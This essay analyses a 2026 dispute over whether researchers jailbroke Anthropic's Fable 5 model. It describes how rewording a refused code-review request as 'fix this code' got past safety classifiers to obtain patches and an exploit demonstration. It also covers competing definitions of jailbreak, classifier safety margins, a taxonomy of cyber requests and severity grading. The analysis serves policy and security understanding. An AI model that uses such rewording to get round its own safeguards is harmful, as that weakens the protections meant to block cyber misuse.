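Sacks argued that the researchers had bypassed the guardrails separating a consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks rejected Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow, because a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Another official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as the same kind of threat, because none surpassed Mythos's level.

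This argument is mainly about the dangerous capabilities that the safeguards hold back. If three ordinary words can get past the safeguards, it is reasonable to ask what else might, even when the first results are harmless. But the argument doesn't show that these particular prompts reached those capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern.

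Officials may have had another reason to act. Nolan cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

### Anthropic's two standards

On 12 June Anthropic described the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It defines a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses a model's safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Thousands of hours of testing before the release had found none. A non-universal jailbreak gets some information in specific circumstances, and Anthropic said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could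 release a new model.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument, but it is a good objection to a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall. It is less effective against an official who thinks Mythos is unusually dangerous and its safeguards must therefore meet a higher standard.

In the same week, Anthropic applied a stricter definition to a different claim. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots of its answers on sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing biological weapons. Persuading the model to continue after it refused in conversation was not enough, the company said, because the separate classifiers still worked.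 Anthropic also said that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

By 30 June Anthropic was defining jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards", with no mention of meaningful help. The Amazon technique meets this definition. By Anthropic's account it fails the stricter one, because it gave access only to routine defensive work. A company can sensibly use a broad definition to sort reports and a strict one to decide which are alarming. But if it calls only techniques that meet the strict definition "true" jailbreaks, outsiders can't easily tell what it is denying.

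### What Moussouris meant by "guardrail bypass"

In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris first describes the Amazon report as a paper on "Fable 5 guardrail bypass techniques". She later lists what defenders need from an AI model: fixing the bugs in a file, explaining why the fix matters and writing tests for the patch. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she writes. But two days before Kahn reported on the post, she had told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" so that Mythos, the model underneath, would find security flaws for them.

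These statements can all be true if "bypass" sometimes refers to what the researchers were attempting and sometimes to what they achieved. They were trying to get around a restriction, but in her view the help they got should not have been restricted at all. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that this was "the model working as intended". The opening phrase of her post may also simply describe the paper's subject.

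Her interviews still make it harder to say that no bypass took place in any sense. An intent-based definition such as NIST's depends on what the researchers were trying to do, and her account is the best public evidence that they were trying to get past the guardrails. Her argument is strongest as a claim about policy, that a model should help with this work no matter who asks. News reports blurred the distinction further. Kahn, for example, writes that she examined a "jailbreak" and found it easy, although she objects to the label.

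She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, but she was campaigning against the export controls. Her account is also only one expert's summary of a document that few other people have seen.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the refusal by saying that its classifiers block some harmless requests on purpose. Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous each request looks from 0 to 100, and its developer mainly wants to stop requests that deserve a rating above 70 (the numbers are invented). Blocking only requests rated above 70 would let through dangerous ones that the classifier underrates. The developer therefore blocks everything above 40, accepting that many harmless requests in this safety margin, between 40 and 70, will be blocked too. A user who rewords a harmless request so that its rating falls from 55 to 35 has got past the classifier without obtaining anything it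 is meant to prevent.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. It distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they go:

- A **minor jailbreak** gets an answer from within the safety margin, or sometimes help that is ambiguous.
- A **narrow harmful jailbreak** unblocks a specific harmful behaviour.
- A **universal jailbreak** unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

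Anthropic rated all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Whether that rating is right depends on what the classifiers are supposed to stop. Anthropic has since published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, as *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. Two of the classes are "dual use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders.

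| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

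Most of what the researchers obtained belongs in the bottom two rows. Fixing a catalogued flaw is benign, and finding a flaw that other models can also find is low-risk. The researchers were much like the student at the garden shop, who bypassed the filter to ask about a discount the shop advertised.

The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. It makes an exception for *finding* flaws that other models can find, but not for *exploiting* them. Under a literal reading of the list, the classifiers should have blocked the one demonstration. Anthropic could reply that a short demonstration of a known flaw is far less than a working weapon, and that it wrote the list after the dispute. Even so, calling the whole finding minor seems a little generous by the company's own criteria.

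### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the result has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. The signatories argued that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that models like Mythos were good at this but not uniquely so. Moussouris,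 who also signed, says her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of what AI models can generally do than of what the researchers found.

The comparison shows how much harm a bypass could do, but not whether one happened. The garden shop's bot breaks its rule if it reveals a secret code, even if the code is already on a coupon website and the shop loses little.

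The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report, which didn't discuss any new vulnerabilities in real code, according to the Washington Examiner. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, Fable 5 might be able to repair flaws that weaker models would miss in unfamiliar code, and its repairs would reveal where those flaws are. Anthropic says it wants to block this kind of flaw-finding, but a test on known and planted flaws can't show whether "fix this code" would have gotten Fable 5 to do it.

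In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, experts say that nobody had demonstrated access to dangerous new capabilities. That was a good reason to doubt the need for an emergency shutdown, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold if somebody used the same prompt on harder code.

### What each definition says

The table lists the two kinds of output separately. It also adds the case of an ordinary programmer who has not seen a refusal, asks Fable 5 to fix some code, and receives a patch for a known flaw.

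| Definition | Researchers get patches | Researchers get the exploit demonstration | Programmer gets a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to get past a restriction | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | No jailbreak |
| Changed prompt, broad reading | Jailbreak, if the review request counts as harmful | Jailbreak, on the same condition | Depends on a hypothetical refusal |
| Changed prompt, strict reading | No jailbreak | No jailbreak | No jailbreak |
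| Reply breaks the policy | No jailbreak | Probably a jailbreak | No jailbreak |
| Evasive aim, forbidden reply and refused direct request | No jailbreak | Probably a jailbreak | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's stricter standard | No jailbreak | No jailbreak, if the help was not meaningful | No jailbreak |

The first row is based on Moussouris's statement that the researchers were trying to bypass the guardrails. They were presumably testing the model, not planning an attack, so a definition that required malice would exclude what they did.

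The broad reading is hard to apply here because Xu and colleagues start from a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. Fable 5 refused to review the code, but that alone doesn't make the request harmful, since software owners routinely ask for security reviews. If the request was only in the safety margin, the model refused it as a precaution.

It is also doubtful that the second prompt asked for the same thing. A review lists what is wrong with the code, whereas a fix changes it. Under Karne's check, two prompts ask for the same thing only if a full answer to either would also satisfy the other. This pair fails in one direction because a review leaves the code unrepaired, so "fix this code" is a poor example of plain rewording. It is closer to a different, permitted request whose answer, a set of patches, reveals much of the review that the model had refused to give.

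The main difficulty for Anthropic is that a repair shows where the flaw was, so no classifier can fully enforce a rule that lets a model repair flaws but not reveal them. Anthropic can restrict who gets repairs, limit which flaws the model will repair, or accept that some information will get out. Moussouris thinks the last option is right for defensive work, while Sacks's argument implies that it is too risky for a model as capable as Mythos.

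Under Anthropic's published policy, the patches were not a jailbreak, even though the researchers evaded a safeguard to get them. The exploit demonstration probably was one, though it was apparently of little use to an attacker. It is uncertain how the researchers obtained the demonstration. If they had to ask for an exploit in further prompts, "fix this code" was only the first step, and the case for calling the whole sequence a jailbreak is stronger than it would seem from that prompt alone.

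### Blocking the technique

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too limited to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

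In late July, Fable 5's safeguards also held in the FAR.AI test described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI ran the test after the new classifier was in place and looked for reliable help with serious attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the June safeguards handled a simple change of request.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh the increase against the 99%. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that, as she had predicted, defenders whose requests trip the classifier now get answers from the weaker Opus 4.8, and that most of them will never qualify for access to Mythos.

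She had made two predictions in June: that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. The block rate counts against the first, at least for the technique in the report, but it is little evidence about other ways of asking. The extra false alarms support the second. They also partly conflict with Anthropic's own list, which classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign work that the classifiers should allow. Anthropic accepted more blocks on this kind of work in order to stop one route to the information.

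### Grading instead of defining

The dispute pushed companies towards grading jailbreaks by severity. On Anthropic's draft scale, which runs from 0 to 4, the Amazon finding would probably score zero if the company's comparison with weaker models is right. A score can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Finding the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, but scores zero now that every scanner detects it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It resembles CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. A shared scale could have let Sacks and Amodei argue about a specific score instead of the word "serious", but it wouldn't have settled whether asking for a fix was a bypass.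 A grader has to decide that something is a jailbreak before scoring it, and a finding that scores zero is still labelled a jailbreak. A scale also doesn't determine who does the grading, and AI companies already contest the severity of outsiders' findings, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.
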